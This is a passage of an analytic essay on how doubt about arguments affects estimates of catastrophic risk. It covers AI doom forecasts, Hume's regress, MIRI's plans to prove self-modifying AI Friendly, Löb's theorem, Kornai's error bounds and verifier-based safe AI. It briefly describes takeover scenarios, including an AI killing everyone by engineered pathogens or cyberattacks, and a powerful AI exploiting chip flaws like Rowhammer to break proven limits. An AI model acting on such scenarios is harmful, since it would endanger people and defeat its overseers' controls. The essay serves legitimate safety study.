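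However, a reader who distrusts the high estimates can't dismiss them either. Suppose she is 99% sure that LeCun is right, takes 0.01% as his figure, and gives the other 1% to the AI Impacts survey's median answer of 10%. Her estimate should be about 0.11%, and about nine tenths of that comes from the view she considers almost certainly wrong. To get down to Price's one in 10 million, she would have to be far more than 99% sure that the worried half of the field is mistaken.

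The stakes in the formula don't have to be astronomical either. If the AI report's flaw probability is 1% and its harm if flawed is one in 1,000, the risk is about one in 100,000. That comes to 83,000 expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people alive today, without counting future generations. Gowers uses the same kind of calculation to argue that mathematicians should work on AI safety if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, because this would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The objection becomes serious if someone starts with a probability like one in 10^20 and makes up for it by multiplying by an immense number of possible future people, because the result then depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can check.

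Price also holds that the burden of proof is heavier on those who want to dismiss the danger, because their mistake would do far more harm. He compares this with criminal trials, where the prosecution carries the burden because convicting an innocent person is so bad. This difference in harm is a good reason for caution in deciding whether to release a system, but it isn't evidence that the catastrophe is more likely.

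### Predictions of near-certain doom

Doubt about an argument lowers estimates close to 100%, including predictions that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who is 99.99% certain of this is also relying on an argument that may be flawed.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that this argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of doom if it is. The total chance of doom then falls from 99.99% to about 91%. The chance of survival rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 11, which is a very large change for anyone deciding whether safety work has any hope. But a 91% chance of doom is still terrifying. Someone who wants to bring the estimate down to 55% in this way has to think there is a 50% chance that the argument is wrong.

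Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make the best-known prediction of this kind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The prediction applies only if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods, so doubts about whether anyone will build it don't count against it. Their reasons, as summarised by International Business Times, are that intelligence isn't capped at the human level, that the goals people specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers can't inspect the plans of a system they have grown rather than designed.

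Defenders of arguments for doom can reply that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one account of how doom happens. A beginner playing chess against a far stronger program can't predict its moves, but he can predict that he will lose. Finding a mistake in his forecast of the tenth move shouldn't change that prediction. In the formula, this means the probability of doom is high even if the particular argument is flawed. If that probability is 80% rather than 10%, a 10% chance of a flaw lowers the total only to about 98%. Yudkowsky's warning that people overlook other routes to the same conclusion supports this reply.

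This is a good reply to objections about a single route. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that making a pathogen is like building with Lego without instructions, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. If he is right, an AI trying to kill everyone might have to use another method.

The reply works less well against doubts about a premise that all the routes share, which is that the system's goals conflict with human survival. If training usually produces goals compatible with human survival, the engineered virus, the cyberattack and the robot factory all become unlikely. The chess player can be sure of losing because he knows the program is trying to win. To put the probability of doom at 99.99%, a person has to be almost completely certain of the shared premise, or believe that doom would be nearly certain even without it.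 The theory of what training produces is too undeveloped to support that much certainty in either direction.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the book's website, notes that other researchers are worried too. In a 2022 survey of 738 researchers, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. This is good evidence against treating the danger as negligible, but it doesn't support near-certainty, because the other 52% gave less than 10%.

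## Whether doubt about arguments ever comes to an end

The reader of the AI report had to estimate how likely its argument is to be flawed. Her estimate rests on another argument, about error rates in other fields and how far they apply to AI, which may also be flawed. If she adjusts for that possibility, she may adjust too little or too much. It isn't obvious where she can stop adjusting, or whether she will have any confidence left when she does.

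### Hume's argument

David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), concluded that strict logic would leave a reasoner with no confidence in any argument. He starts from mathematics, where the rules are certain but people make mistakes in applying them. He argues that we should therefore think of our reason as a cause that normally produces truth but sometimes fails, and trust it according to its record. Hume observes that no mathematician fully trusts a new proof at once. The mathematician becomes more confident each time he goes over it, more so when his friends approve, and most confident when the whole learned world accepts it.

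Hume thinks even the simplest sums are only probable. Merchants don't treat a long column of figures as certain, and someone could shorten the column little by little to just two numbers without finding the point at which a probable sum became a certain one. And if every single addition were certain, the whole column would be certain too. The arithmetic supports him. If a clerk makes one mistake per 1,000 additions, the rate that Ord and colleagues guess for simple calculations, a column of 1,000 additions has a 63% chance of containing a mistake.

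Hume then argues that a person's judgement of his own reliability is also fallible, so he has to correct for it, and then correct the correction, without end. According to Hume, each correction weakens the original belief a little, and nothing finite can survive endless reductions. He concludes that the rules of logic require "a total extinction of belief".

Hume admits that nobody, himself included, has ever sincerely believed this for long. He gives a psychological explanation, which is that after one or two corrections the thinking becomes strained and unnatural and stops having much effect on what people believe.

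Later philosophers have mostly criticized the argument. *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, a paper on its reception, quotes David Stove's verdict that it is "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". That seems too harsh, because the early steps are right and other very able people have made the mistake at the end.

### The missing term

Hume gives no figures, but in *Fading Foundations*, a book about endless chains of reasons, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) point out that he counts the case where the earlier judgement is right and leaves out the case where it is wrong. This is like calculating the probability of harm without the term P(X | not A) P(not A).

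One of their numerical examples fits a safety argument well. Suppose the argument gives a system a 90% chance of being safe, and the reader would put the chance at 30% if the argument turned out to be flawed. She is 90% confident that it is sound. Her estimate should be

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

Her 90% confidence in the argument came from her own assessment of it. Suppose she is 90% confident in that assessment, and would have only 30% confidence in the argument if the assessment were wrong. Her confidence in the argument then drops to 84%, by the same sum, and her estimate of safety becomes

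0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.804

If she also doubts her confidence in the assessment in the same way, that confidence drops to 84%, her confidence in the argument to 80.4%, and her estimate of safety to 78.2%. The table compares this with what she would get by multiplying the 90% figures together and leaving out the second term.

| Levels of doubt | Multiplying only | With the second term |
|---|---|---|
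| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 81% | 84% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 65.6% | 78.2% |
| 10 | 31.4% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 10.9% | 75.0% |
| Without end | 0% | 75% |

The right-hand column can't fall below 30%, because each entry is a weighted average of 90% and 30%. It settles at 75% because each level changes the estimate by 60% as much as the level before.

Even if the reliabilities are simply multiplied together, their product doesn't always approach zero. Atkinson and Peijnenburg credit this observation to the philosopher W. V. Quine's lectures on Hume. If the successive reliabilities were 99%, 99.99%, 99.9999% and so on, their product would never fall below 98.9%. So Hume was also wrong to think that an endless series of reductions must use up any finite quantity.

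Further doubt can restore some confidence. Suppose a reader gives a proof a 50% chance of being wrong because of Boas's remark about mathematics papers. She then decides that there is a 20% chance that the remark doesn't apply to this proof, in which case she would put the chance of a flaw at 5%. Her overall estimate falls to 41%.

The philosopher C. I. Lewis made Hume's mistake in 1929, when he argued that every probability must rest on something certain because the probability would shrink to zero in an endless chain. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in 1948. Hans Reichenbach pointed out the missing term to both of them. Russell conceded within a month, but Lewis challenged Reichenbach to produce an endless chain that gave a probability other than zero. Reichenbach apparently had not done so when he died in 1953, but Atkinson and Peijnenburg's chains meet the challenge.

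The statistician Leonard Savage and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher also worried that if every probability is itself only probable, people might never be able to work out the one they started with. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011), in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities*, reply that an endless hierarchy can still give the original claim a definite probability. In the example, this is because each further level affects the estimate less. Suppose the reader has no idea how far to trust her judgement at the third level, so that her confidence in it could be anything from 0% to 100%. Her estimate of safety would still lie between 58.8% and 80.4%. If she didn't run out of ideas until the tenth level, the range would be only 0.6 percentage points wide.

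Hume thought that remote doubts have little effect because the mind tires of them, but on this account they ought to have little effect even on a mind that never tires.

The effect of further doubts can shrink very slowly, though. If the 90% in the example were 99.9% and the 30% were 0.1%, the estimate would start at 99.9% and fall towards 50%, taking about 350 levels to get halfway there. In extreme cases, the far end of the chain affects the estimate however long the chain is, because successive judgements get closer and closer to always being right or wrong together, and do so quickly enough. Safety arguments are unlikely to behave like this, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed.

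The reader also needs some basis for the 90% and the 30%. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept that people can question such numbers in turn, which leads to a network of chains instead of a single one. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* denies that their examples show an endless chain justifying a belief at all. A reader who only wants to know whether her estimate will fall to zero doesn't need to settle that dispute. But she can't use the mathematics to choose the 30%, which is the number people disagree about most for advanced AI.

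### Applying the formula to its own source

Ord and colleagues expected readers to point out that their paper might be wrong too. They agree that it might, and calculate what would follow. Suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that the paper is so flawed that people should take stated probabilities at face value after all. The paper's example raises a stated one in a billion to about one in a million. A reader with this much doubt should therefore estimate

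0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6 ≈ 10^-7

Ord and colleagues conclude that even serious doubt about their method should change the result by no more than a factor of ten. That is right for 90% doubt, which gives an estimate of one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure of one in a billion. With 99% doubt the estimate would be about one in 90 million. A reader would have to be roughly 99.9% sure that the method is wrong to reach about one in 500 million, which is within a factor of two of the report's figure.

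This doesn't show that their method is right. Any method that produces a much larger number is protected against doubt in the same way, because the largest number tends to dominate an average. If someone made up a method that put the risk at one in 10, and a reader gave it a 0.1% chance of being correct, her estimate would have to be at least one in 10,000. The reply by Ord and colleagues is convincing because their formula follows from the axioms of probability, so 10% is very little trust to place in it.

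They go too far when they add that their method could lead to incorrect conclusions only if decision theory itself were flawed. The formula can be perfectly correct while the two values of one in a thousand are badly wrong. (The paper does contain at least one small error, since it calls the lost Mars Climate Orbiter the "Mars Climate Observer". Nothing in the argument depends on the name.)

### How certain anyone can be

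A mathematical proof is an extreme case, because the theorem can't be false if the proof is correct. Alexander notes in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* that all the remaining doubt about a proved theorem is doubt about whether somebody made a mistake. He refers to an earlier post, *Infinite Certainty*, in which Yudkowsky argued against giving such a theorem a probability of 100%.

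People in this debate told a story about a man who kept betting that he could tell whether a number was prime. He worked out the answers in his head and may have felt completely certain every time, but he finally got one wrong and lost.

Some people think warnings like this have gone too far. A confidence of 99.9% means being wrong about once in 1,000 similar judgements, which is sometimes achievable. With a calculator, the man could probably have gone through the first thousand odd numbers and made at most one mistake. He wouldn't need to be that reliable about all of mathematics, as long as he could tell easy questions from hard ones. Similarly, someone who has studied a criminal case in detail might reasonably put the chance of guilt at one in 1,000, while someone who has read about it for five minutes should say 10% or 30%. On this view, showing that people are often overconfident isn't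 enough to show that a particular estimate is too low.

A record of past judgements can often settle this disagreement, so the two sides don't have to rely on opinion. One participant tested himself on general knowledge and got two out of ten questions wrong at a stated confidence of 96%. That is only weak evidence of overconfidence, since a person whose 96% was accurate would do that badly about 6% of the time. A few hundred questions would have shown him whether he was overconfident. Nobody can yet run such a test on safety arguments for advanced AI, because nobody has judged a thousand of them and then found out which were sound.

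Extreme confidence can go badly wrong when there is no track record behind it. Alexander quotes a creationist who calculated odds of 10^4,478,296 to 1 that God created the living cell. Alexander doesn't dispute the arithmetic. But the figure is the odds against a cell's proteins coming together purely by chance in one particular way, and the creationist used it as the odds against life arising without God. He didn't allow for the possibility that his calculation didn't apply.

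A general ban on tiny probabilities can't be right either. In the lottery with a billion players, giving every player at least a one in 1,000 chance of winning would make the chances add up to at least a million instead of 1. But a safety team that reports a probability of one in a billion has usually reached it through a series of inferences about one particular system, and a mistake in any of them could change the answer enormously.

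Doubt about proofs also conflicts with the standard rules of probability, which give every necessary truth a probability of 1. A reader who is 99% sure of a correctly proved theorem is breaking those rules. Atkinson and Peijnenburg report a complaint by the philosopher William Alston that, under these rules, good and bad grounds lead to the same probability. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 has a probability of 1 even for a person who believes it because all crows are black. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that nothing could raise a probability already at its maximum.

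That answer suits an ideal reasoner who sees every logical consequence, but it is less useful to someone who may have misread a line of a proof. Hume probably had the most workable idea for such a person, which is to treat the mathematician or proof checker as an instrument with a record, and to ask how often instruments of that kind give wrong answers. This gives the person an error rate to use, though they still break a rule for ideal reasoners.

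### When another level is worth adding

Suppose the reader of the AI report is 90% confident that the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and 10% confident that the chance is 10%. The weighted average is 1.09%. That figure already includes her doubt about the estimate, so she can use it in the formula without a separate calculation for that doubt. Atkinson and Peijnenburg cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the general point that people can always rewrite probabilities of probabilities as ordinary ones.

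She needs another level only if she has left something out. For instance, her 10% doubt about the estimate might be too low. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it should be 50%, then questions this second 10% in the same way, and so on. The next table is based on these invented numbers and the same assumption that one flawed argument in 1,000 leads to catastrophe.

| Doubt included | Probability of catastrophe, per million |
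|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| The report's argument may be flawed | 1.0 |
| Her estimate of that chance may be wrong | 10.9 |
| Her doubt about the estimate may be too low | 14.9 |
| One level more | 16.4 |
| All further levels | 17.5 |

If the highest acceptable risk were 10 per million, the second correction would change her decision and none of the later ones would. To see in advance whether a correction is worth making, she can multiply the chance that her current estimate is wrong by the difference between that estimate and the one she would use if it were wrong. The result is large for the second correction because 0.1% is far from 10%. If she had started with a 5% chance of a flaw, the same doubt would have raised it only to 5.5%.

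Rescher advises that at some point in an endless regress of this sort, "enough is enough". Atkinson and Peijnenburg add that she can calculate that point once she decides how much error she can tolerate. In this example, a fourth level of doubt adds about 1.6 per million. She would probably learn more by spending the time on the report itself, where a single mistake in the specification could matter far more.

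## Proofs that an AI is Friendly

An AI that improves its own program may go through a great many versions, and a mistake in any of them could damage its goals. MIRI's interest in proof came from this problem. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an AI that has to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a single catastrophic one. (MIRI still went by the name Singularity Institute then.)

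Advocates of these proofs expected a Friendly AI to keep its goals even when it could change them. Gandhi doesn't want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to. An AI with good goals should refuse such changes too, as long as it can correctly predict what each change will do. The proofs were meant to make those predictions reliable.

Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted guarantees about what an AI is trying to do and how it rewrites itself, but had no hope of proving what would happen in the world. Someone inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue could not tell that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but might be able to tell that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. The researchers thought such guarantees might be feasible because code runs on a chip, whose behavior is almost perfectly predictable. An AI can try another plan if one fails, but if it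 damages its own goals, it may have no reason to repair them.

### Ten steps and ten thousand steps

In September 2005, Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if its *axioms*, the assumptions it starts from, don't contradict one another, because there are "no independent sources of failure". He valued proof for this reliability rather than for certainty, since the axioms might contradict one another without anyone knowing. MIRI later reprinted the comment to clarify what he meant by "provable".

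Yudkowsky's book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) bases the idea of proving that an AI is Friendly on chip design. A chip with 155 million transistors has to be right when it leaves the factory, because nobody can patch it later. Engineers choose the main intermediate steps of a proof that the chip is correct, and a complex program fills in the rest. A simple verifier then checks every step, because a person reading ten billion steps would probably miss a mistake. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI changing its own code could do both the engineers' part and the programs' part.

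Suppose that each of a million rewrites has a one in a million chance of ruining the AI's goals, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Suppose an AI rewrites its own code only when it has proved the change harmless, and all the proofs use the same axioms and verifier. If the axioms and verifier are correct, no rewrite does any damage. If there is a 1% chance that either is flawed, the total chance of damage is at most 1%, however many rewrites there are.

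| Number of rewrites | Chance of damage with a separate one-in-a-million chance each | Chance of damage with one shared 1% chance, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 1% |

For fewer than about 10,000 rewrites, the proofs in this example may be the worse choice. A 1% chance of error is the low end of the range that published error rates suggest for a new safety argument. If the chance were 30%, the proofs would still more than halve the danger from a million rewrites, but the result would not be safe.

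Without proofs, keeping the total chance of failure to 1% would require a chance of about one in 100 million per rewrite. Engineers would need about 300 million representative trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the chance is that low. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post introducing a paper by Yudkowsky and his colleague Herreshoff, rejects statistical testing for any rewrite that could be catastrophic. The comparison is a little unfair to testing, though, because rewrites that have passed the same tests may share weaknesses. If so, their failures wouldn't be independent, and the 63% figure would be too high.

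The 2013 post also tightens the condition by requiring the axioms to be true. In 2005 Yudkowsky asked only that they be consistent, but consistent assumptions can still be false. The driverless shuttle's four assumptions, for example, don't contradict one another, yet they fail on wet leaves.

### What a million proofs have in common

All the proofs use one specification of Friendliness. If it leaves out something people care about, every proof can be correct while every rewrite keeps the omission. In his chapter, Yudkowsky calls this *philosophical failure*, which means trying to build the wrong thing, so that nobody benefits even if the attempt succeeds. Proofs mainly address *technical failure*, in which the code doesn't work the way its programmers think it does.

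The proofs also assume that the chip behaves as ideal logic, which real chips don't quite do. In the Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of memory until bits flip in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to change. Omohundro, a computer scientist who works on provable safety, mentions Rowhammer when describing how engineers model a chip in layers, each relying on the one below. He thinks weak models often suffice against a typical human attacker, but expects a powerful AI to look for their weaknesses. An AI with a provably stable program could therefore end up running a slightly different program.

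Any bug in the verifier is an error shared by every rewrite it checks. Suppose a bug lets through one harmful rewrite in a million. After a million rewrites there is a 63% chance that the verifier has let one through, and after ten million it almost certainly has. Extra rewrites push the chance of harm from a flawed verifier towards 100%, much as extra flights do for faulty aircraft software, though they don't make the verifier more likely to have a bug. An AI that searches for rewrites the verifier will accept may also hit the bug sooner than it would by chance.

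### The objection from cryptography

An early critic of the Singularity Institute's plans feared that researchers would prove a design safe and then discover that the proof was wrong or used the wrong formal definition of safety. Cryptographers were still making both mistakes after decades of work. The critic expected a proof of Friendliness to be harder than a proof of security, probably much harder, and did not think researchers would have decades to improve their methods.

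Someone asked why proofs of Friendliness should be compared with security proofs for ciphers, when proofs that ordinary algorithms are correct seem to fail less often. The critic guessed that this is because programmers can test algorithms and discard most of the wrong ones before anyone tries to prove them correct. Correctness is also easier to define than security. A sorting program is correct if it puts a list in order without losing anything, whereas a cipher has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. Friendliness looks even harder to test and define than security. Releasing a superhuman AI is not a safe way to find out whether it is Friendly, and nobody has defined Friendliness as clearly as correct sorting.

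This is a strong objection, but with machine-checked proofs, the fear of a wrong definition or a wrong model seems better founded than the fear of a wrong proof. The studies of verified programs found no case in which the proved code failed to meet its specification, but they did find bugs in specifications and in the code's surroundings. A contributor to *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, complains that the designer chooses a model and proves the design secure within it, and then an attacker who has never heard of the model gets round the system "after two beers' worth of analysis".

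MIRI drew on the same history in its 2013 post. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only by factoring a very large number into primes. Mathematicians believe this is hard, but nobody has proved it. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, which Rabin's proof hadn't covered. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of another system, RSA, by studying the error messages it returned after failed attempts. Other attackers measure a computer's power consumption or radiation. MIRI also mentions the "provably secure" signature scheme with the faulty proof.

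MIRI concluded that nobody can be 100% certain that a specification captures everything people care about, or that a complex proof has no mistake. It expected the specification to be a worse problem for Friendliness than for security or ordinary safety, because it involves a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. MIRI still recommended proofs because they are more precise than any other method, complement testing, and, other things being equal, justify more confidence than anyone could have without them. It didn't expect to prove a whole AI correct, and suggested that engineers might design only the top layer of control to allow proofs.

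The post sums this up by saying that "If we prove it correct, it might work", and that without a proof it definitely won't. The first claim is a fair statement of what a proof can do. The second is much too strong, because many flawed proofs have true conclusions, and an AI might turn out to be safe without any proof. If an AI without a correct proof were certain to fail, and MIRI's proof had a 1% chance of being flawed, MIRI would have to expect at least a 1% chance of disaster even after doing everything it set out to do. The slogan probably wasn't a considered estimate.

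### What "provably Friendly" meant

People often accused Yudkowsky of promising a "provably Friendly" AI. When MIRI wrote its post, it couldn't find an example of him using the phrase, and its staff tried to avoid such phrases because readers took them as a 100% guarantee.

A year later, a reader sent MIRI several passages that could have caused the confusion, and MIRI added them to the post. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had used the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it. In a comment that month, he described a Friendly AI that improves itself "provably correctly". That December he wrote that the only way he could see to hit a target as narrow as Friendly AI was for programmers with strong insight into intelligence to build a mind whose self-modifications were provably correct or provably noncatastrophic.

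These passages show that Yudkowsky thought provable self-modification was possible and saw no alternative to it. But two of the three, like the 2005 comment, are about the AI's rewrites of itself, and none contains a promise to prove that the AI will do no harm in the world. The 2010 paper, which he co-wrote, rules out guarantees about final outcomes. Still, the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" invites the stronger reading, so readers weren't entirely to blame for the misunderstanding.

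A critic can still object that the disclaimer concedes the point that matters most to the public. A proof that an AI will keep trying to do what its specification describes is worth much less to someone who doubts the specification.

### One error in 10^64 operations

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) proposed research that could "actually guarantee" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) poses no existential threat, which was more than MIRI had promised. AGI here means an AI at least as autonomous and rational as a human being. Kornai put the tolerable failure rate at one error in 10^64 logical operations.

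Kornai credits the original idea to Yudkowsky's early work, which he says sought mathematical guarantees against an existential threat. But the work he cites, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), was meant to describe the design features and mental architecture of a benevolent AI, which isn't the same as proving it harmless. An earlier version of Kornai's paper instead cited the 2006 draft of the chapter with the chip example. That was a better choice, although the proofs there are about self-modification.

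The appendix to Kornai's paper derives the figure from a guideline for radioactive equipment, to keep emissions several orders of magnitude below the natural background. For the background risk of extinction, he takes the five great mass extinctions of the last half billion years, or one every 100 million years. He then imagines an AGI that could press a fatal button. If it performs 10^56 operations a year, it performs 10^64 in 100 million years. At one error in 10^64 operations, it would press the button by mistake about as often as mass extinctions occur naturally. That leaves no safety margin, despite the guideline. A thousandfold margin would require one error in 10^67.

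The figure of 10^56 also seems to be a mistake. Kornai describes it as the limit of one operation per Planck time, which is about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. A year contains only about 6 × 10^50 Planck times, so his number is about 170,000 times too high. The next table shows how the tolerance depends on the assumed speed.

| Assumed speed | Operations per year | Tolerable rate of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in Kornai's rounding | 10^17 | 1 in 10^25 |
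| One operation per Planck time | 6 × 10^50 | 1 in 6 × 10^58 |
| Kornai's figure | 10^56 | 1 in 10^64 |

The tolerances differ by up to 39 orders of magnitude, but every row corresponds to the same risk of one extinction per 100 million years on average. The requirement is therefore a risk of one in 100 million per year, which people can compare with other risks. It is still very strict. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the risk of extinction given a flaw would have to be below one in a million per year.

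Dividing that risk among the operations makes sense only if each operation has its own separate chance of going wrong. A reader made this point on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of the earlier version, also titled *Bounding the impact of AGI*. The reader recalled an old analogy of Yudkowsky's, in which trees fall on houses and crush laptops more often than a chip designer could tolerate a single transistor failing. Chips are reliable anyway, because in such accidents all the transistors fail together. Yudkowsky's case for proof uses the same reasoning, which makes Kornai's unit of measurement a poor one.

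Other readers of the earlier version, which put the tolerance at 10^-63, had different complaints. One liked the comparison with natural background risk but objected to the way Kornai counted deaths. He assumes a billion victims every 100 million years, which comes to ten deaths a year, far fewer than wasps and bees cause. The reader thought this count ignored all the future generations that extinction would prevent. (The tolerance depends only on how often extinctions occur, not on the death count.) Another warned that excessive caution can raise the total risk, and called it unrealistic to insist on a proof short enough for humans to verify. A third said that their own confidences never differed by 63 orders of magnitude, and that such a difference would be a sign of overconfidence.

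### Short proofs that anyone can check

Kornai argues that only mathematics could meet his standard, a guarantee good to 64 digits, because physical measurements are too imprecise. Physicists know one property of the electron to 12 digits but the strength of gravity to only four, and they take about 20 years to gain a digit. His conclusion doesn't follow, because the precision with which we've measured gravity doesn't limit our confidence that a dropped stone will fall. Kornai says that a rough bound can be more reliable than a precise calculation, and a physical safety device could also work with a wide margin.

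He is more cautious about mathematics than this suggests. He describes three published errors that went unnoticed for a while. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map had a flaw that nobody found until 1890. A mistake in a 1939 quantum physics calculation went unnoticed until 1947, when a Japanese team found it after first making the same mistake themselves. In 2007, physicists corrected a calculation about the electron that had gone into the official tables of constants. At most three million papers have ever been published in mathematics and physics, so three errors give a rate of at least 10^-6 per paper.

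This lower bound is very weak because it counts only the errors Kornai happened to mention. Ord and colleagues' minimum for scientific papers is a thousand times higher. If one paper counts as one operation, even 10^-6 is 58 orders of magnitude above Kornai's tolerance.

Kornai's answer is to avoid long proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, takes up about 20,000 pages, and no more than a couple of hundred people can judge it. Kornai imagines offering them a bet in which they enter a room and push a button, then get 100 dollars if the proof is free of errors and die if it isn't. He doesn't expect many to accept. He thinks nearly everyone who knows the proof of the first Sylow theorem, a basic result in the same field, would take the same bet on it. Two people took two weeks to write a 350-line version of that proof for a computer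 to check. One LessWrong reader agreed to enter the room with everyone they knew, but only if the theorem was true or they had a week to study the proof first.

Kornai is probably right that short proofs are much safer, but he goes too far in claiming that the odds against humanity being wrong about such mathematics are far longer than 10^64 to 1. Suppose that everyone who has ever lived, roughly 100 billion people, had checked a new short proof every second for 60 years, and no accepted proof had ever turned out to be wrong. That would be about 2 × 10^20 proofs, which at best would support an error rate of around one in 10^20.

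Independent checks would reach Kornai's figure of one in 10^64 much faster. If each checker misses a given mistake one time in 100, and the checkers are fully independent, 32 of them are enough. But mathematicians learn from the same textbooks and have similar brains. If there is even a one in a trillion chance that they all miss the same mistake, adding more checkers can't bring the chance of missing it below one in a trillion. No argument that people could check seems able to support Kornai's figure, because the argument would have to show that shared mistakes are as rare as that figure requires, and the people checking it could share a mistake too.

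Kornai replies in advance that degrees of belief are irrelevant here. Sylow's theorem holds for every AI, whatever anyone believes, just as no AI can square the circle with ruler and compass. *Provably safe systems* (2023) relies on the same idea, that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. This is true, and it makes proofs attractive against an opponent cleverer than the people who wrote them. But people must decide whether to release an AI based on their belief that the theorem is correct and applies. Killing people isn't mathematically impossible, as squaring the circle is, so any proof that an AI won't do it depends on assumptions about the AI and the world.

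### A theorem to make AI moral

The theorem Kornai wants would come from ethics. In 1978, the philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that any agent, meaning a being that acts for a purpose, must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents to be consistent. In outline, an agent regards its purpose as good. Freedom and a minimum of well-being are necessary for acting at all, so the agent must regard these as good too, and must claim a right to them. Since the only ground for this claim is being an agent, every other agent has the same right. Kornai hopes to turn this argument into a formal, machine-checked proof, which any AI capable of following it would have to accept, whatever its goals.

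Gewirth's argument looks weakest where it moves from needing freedom to having a right to it. A burglar needs darkness, but he has no right to it. Gewirth's defenders would answer that freedom, unlike darkness, is necessary for every purpose, but it isn't obvious why that turns a need into a right. Kornai quotes the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who was sure that the argument had to be wrong somewhere and saw the task as finding where.

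Gewirth's argument is also long, at 380 pages in full and 60 in a skeleton version. Kornai gives good reasons for trusting only proofs as simple as Sylow's, so he would need a far shorter version than anyone has produced.

He discusses what could go wrong even with a perfect proof. An AI might not recognise humans as agents, much as people don't see a goldfish as one. Or it might accept the theorem and break it anyway, as people do when they take another slice of cheesecake against their better judgement. To deal with AIs that ignore the argument, he hopes for a second theorem showing that any system of logic that outdoes the one used in the proof must also prove the ethical principle. Moral AIs would then have an evolutionary advantage and could restrain the others. He calls his remarks on this speculative, and nobody had proved either theorem when he wrote.

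Kornai concedes that a strong enough burst of gamma rays can always reset part of a computer's memory. For any real machine, the chance of that is far greater than one in 10^64 operations, so by his own account no AI could meet the tolerance, however good its ethics. These objections do not affect his preference for short proofs or his idea of judging risks from AI against natural ones.

### From proofs to probabilities

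Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ran into a problem in logic before they reached questions of ethics. An AI that makes only provably safe rewrites might try to approve a successor on the ground that the successor also relies on proofs, and whatever it proves will be true. Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out. A consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. So the AI can't trust every proof by a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. It could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then its descendants would grow weaker with each rewrite.

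Their 2013 paper offered partial ways around this for AIs that reason by strict logic. It left the problem open for AIs that reason with probabilities, as any AI acting in the real world would have to. In the post introducing the paper, Yudkowsky admitted that a realistic AI would work very differently. He defended the approach by analogy with chess, arguing that someone who can't say how to play perfect chess even with unlimited computing power doesn't understand the game well enough to build a chess computer.

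One commenter doubted that the model was worth studying, arguing that there might be about 10^10 equally plausible models of a future AI, so this one was very unlikely to be relevant. The number looks invented, but the doubt has held up well, since today's leading AI systems don't improve by proving theorems about their own code.

A few people have continued this research. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) acknowledge that Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for the proof-based approach. They study agents that choose whatever has the best expected result, and sketch conditions under which such agents keep their properties as they change. *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with the same problem, broadens it to the question of when one intelligence can trust another. Its author had no funding for the work and asked readers for donations.

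Using probabilities instead of proofs avoids Löb's obstacle, but it may bring back the problem that made proof attractive. If an AI approves rewrites that are only very probably harmless, each one again carries a small chance of damage. Over a million rewrites, a one-in-a-million chance each time could add up to 63%, unless the AI can show that the rewrites mostly share a single risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since become known for the warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rather than for a plan for proof. Their point that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them is also a problem for the old programme. A proof that an AI keeps its goals has to refer to the part of the program that contains them, and nobody can yet identify that part in a trained network. *Provably safe systems* calls it too pessimistic to give up on proof for this reason, and expects researchers to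 extract formal descriptions from trained networks and reason about those. MIRI's leaders don't think anyone should build superhuman AI by present methods in the hope that this will work.

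## Computed upper bounds on harm

Computing a bound on harm avoids one obstacle to proving an AI Friendly, because nobody has to find the goals inside a trained network. In the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues call *guaranteed safe AI*, the network can remain a black box that only proposes actions. A verifier uses a world model to work out what might happen after each proposed action and checks this against a specification. The system carries out only the actions that pass.

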